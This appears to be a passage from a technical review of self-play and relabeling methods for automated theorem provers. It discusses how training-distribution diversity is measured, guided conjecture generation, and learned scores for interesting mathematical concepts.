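Chen and Li propose a way to measure the diversity of a training distribution. Draw a theorem from the distribution, take τ random steps along the edges, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. The diversity is

1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x))

where the sum runs over all theorems. The weight π(x) is proportional to how often a very long walk visits x. For a simple random walk, in which every neighbor is equally likely, it is proportional to the number of neighbors. Diversity is high when the steps spread the probability over many theorems, and low when most of it stays on a few.

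Suppose a toy graph has two separate triangles, one containing 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4, and the other containing three theorems of logic. Every theorem has two neighbors, so we set π(x) = 2, and we take τ = 1. If training uses only the first triangle, with equal probabilities, one random step leaves a probability of 1/3 on each of its theorems. The sum is 3 × (1/9)/2 = 1/6, so the diversity is 6. If training uses all six theorems equally, the sum is 6 × (1/36)/2 = 1/12, so the diversity is 12.

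| Training theorems | Diversity |
|---|---|
| A single theorem | 4 |
| One triangle, equally | 6 |
| 90% from one triangle, 10% from the other | 7.3 |
| Both triangles, equally | 12 |

The third row shows that a few examples from a neglected area raise the diversity only a little. This is only an illustration, because Chen and Li assume that the graph is connected. They also scale the weights to add up to 1, which would change 6 and 12 to 1/2 and 1.

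Chen and Li prove that high diversity in the training distribution guarantees a large expanded set, as long as the prover learns most of the distribution. But both quantities depend on the number of theorems rather than the number of ideas. Suppose a graph has one cluster of 100 sums, all neighbors of each other, and ten separate triangles, each containing a different idea. Training equally on the sums gives a diversity of 9,900, while training equally on the 30 theorems in the triangles gives only 60. The measure is more informative when clusters are about the same size, as in the graphs they use to analyze it. Similar sizes are unlikely in arithmetic, where a single pattern can produce any number of theorems.

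### An untested way out of a cluster

Chen and Li also propose a better conjecturer, which gives more weight to neighbors that increase diversity. It finds them by comparing where τ random steps from each neighbor might lead. Theorems in the same cluster share many more destinations than theorems in different clusters, so the conjecturer favors the few neighbors outside the current cluster.

The effect could be large. Suppose each theorem has edges to the 99 others in its cluster and to three theorems in other clusters. A simple random walk leaves the cluster with probability 3/102 per step, so it stays for 34 steps on average. If the graph is regular, the improved conjecturer would leave about three-quarters of the time. Chen and Li prove a faster guarantee for a special class of clustered graphs. They expect a similar benefit for others but haven't proved it.

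Chen and Li have not tested the algorithm on a real prover, and their paper contains no experiments. In practice, the hardest part would be meeting the third and fourth assumptions together. A program can easily list statements that differ from a theorem by a small edit, but small edits can change the difficulty a lot. In the earlier arithmetic example, n + 0 = n is an axiom, while 0 + n = n needs induction. Chen and Li allow any set of edges that meets the assumptions, even one that a person couldn't interpret, but a program still has to find those edges.

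Their graph also contains only theorems, so their conjecturer never proposes a false statement, whereas Minimo's often does. Reached theorems fit this assumption better than Minimo's conjectures do, because each one comes with a proof. But Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer starts from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine X → Y and Y → Z into X → Z, while a proof search routinely combines facts. The exponential guarantee therefore doesn't apply directly to relabeling.

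### Evidence from STP

Language-model self-play offers some experimental evidence, but it is indirect because the conjecturers propose theorems instead of reaching them during a search. In Dong and Ma's STP, the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, then writes a related theorem. Its training rewards conjectures that the current prover can barely prove. The prover attempts these conjectures along with the original statements and trains on the correct proofs.

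This reward alone isn't enough for STP to produce good conjectures, so Dong and Ma added filters that remove inelegant and artificially complicated statements. Such filters can improve individual statements without making the collection more varied, because many elegant theorems can use the same trick.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another system for generating Lean conjectures, lists mode collapse among STP's problems, meaning that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around certain topics even when the theorems it starts from are diverse. The same could happen with relabeling, since varied original goals don't ensure that the theorems a search reaches along the way are varied too.

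### What the guide changed in self-guided self-play

Bailey and colleagues, who include Dong and Ma, use a language model called the guide to keep their conjecturer's statements relevant and clear. The conjecturer's reward for a statement is the guide's score multiplied by the reward for difficulty.

The guide rates how relevant the statement is to an unsolved target problem (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). If the complexity rating is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is

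relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to four possible statements.

| Proposed statement | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful and simple | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The same, with an unnecessary premise | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Unrelated but simple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Directly useful, with several unrelated alternatives in the conclusion | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

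The formula penalizes complexity much more than irrelevance. An unrelated statement can score more than half as much as a directly useful one, but a convoluted statement always scores zero.

That strictness is meant to prevent the long, convoluted conclusions that appeared without the guide. Over 80% of the unguided statements eventually had conclusions that listed alternatives, compared with less than 10% of the target problems and a similar share of the guided statements. One target problem was about the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the guided conjecturer wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case that a proof of the target could use, while the unguided one wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

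These results show that the guide kept the statements simple, but not that it kept them varied. It scores each statement separately, so a hundred copies of the same useful lemma would all get the same high score. Bailey and colleagues also wrote the scoring rules after looking for flaws in problems generated during a long test run, so a new kind of flaw could go unnoticed. They expect that the guide would need training to help with the hardest problems.

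The target problems are probably a more important source of variety. In each round, the conjecturer writes one statement for every target that the prover hasn't yet solved, so it can't spend a whole round on one target. The full system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which suggests the extra practice was broad enough to be useful. It also overtook STP after about a million model outputs. But the systems differ in several ways (for example, STP's conjecturer starts from solved problems), so the comparison doesn't show how much variety contributed.

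A relabeling system could copy this arrangement by limiting how many reached theorems it keeps from each original goal. Ota and colleagues choose goals uniformly, with no such limit, so if 90% of the reached theorems are variations on one idea, about 90% of the runs will have one of those variations as their goal.

### Can a program learn what is interesting?

Another approach is to score theorems by how interesting they are. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn such a score for mathematical concepts. Their system, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and builds new definitions and conjectures from them. For example, it can use multiplication to define divisibility, where x divides y if some number z satisfies y = x × z. An existing automated prover then tries to settle the conjectures.

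FERMAT needs a score because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to explore them all. In the learned version, the score is a short Python program. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, a method called FunSearch. EvoAbstract, the researchers' extension of FunSearch, also saves useful parts of these programs for later ones. The researchers judged each program by how many items from a list of known mathematics FERMAT rediscovered in 60 seconds. The list had 180 items for number theory and 67 for a finite field with 27 elements.

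The table gives the average number of items rediscovered. The two number-theory columns differ in the definitions that FERMAT started with.

| Score for choosing concepts | Number theory, from zero and successor | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
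| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned scores did much better than the hand-written ones, especially when FERMAT started with basic arithmetic. The differences between FunSearch and EvoAbstract are too small to mean much, since each figure is an average of only four runs with widely varying results.

The novelty score is the most relevant to variety, because it compares a concept's examples with those of other concepts. It did about as well as random choice, but this is weak evidence against rewarding novelty. The formula printed in the paper gives the share of concepts that have the same examples, so a concept with more duplicates gets a *higher* score. If the code follows this formula, the experiment tested the opposite of novelty. The best hand-written score, comprehensibility, favors concepts that take few steps to build.

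The learned scores rated the concept "equals" too highly, which led FERMAT to produce many redundant or empty statements. They were also trained on a human-written list, so they may favor material that resembles a textbook. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not use the scores to choose training theorems for a prover, so it is still an open question whether such a score would improve the selection of reached theorems.

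### Has anyone measured the variety of relabeled theorems?

The main relabeling experiments did not measure how many different proof ideas the training theorems contain. Poesia and colleagues report that each proof search can yield hundreds of new, unique statements, but "unique" only means that no two are identical. Their other results are about difficulty, proof length and success rates. Aygün and colleagues counted the problems their prover solved, and Ota and colleagues counted the theorems reached, excluding special cases.

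Tests on human-written theorems offer some indirect evidence of variety. Minimo proved four of Kleene's logic theorems only after its last round of training. Two were about "if and only if", one was about double negation, and one was the law that turns "A and B together imply C" into "A implies that B implies C". A prover trained on only one narrow pattern would be unlikely to prove all four. In arithmetic, only the final version proved that adding m to the successor of n gives the successor of n + m. That proof needs induction, which relabeled proofs rarely contain, so Minimo probably learned to use induction from conjectures it set out to prove.

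A simple program could measure variety directly by listing the rules that each cleaned-up proof uses, in order, and counting the distinct lists. The proofs of 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4 would count as one. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 would count as another because it applies the second axiom twice, even though the idea is the same. A better test, which would take more compute, is to train the policy on some of the theorems and check how much this raises the probability it gives to proofs of the rest. If training on a hundred theorems makes the proofs of the other nine hundred nearly certain, those nine hundred add little variety for that prover.
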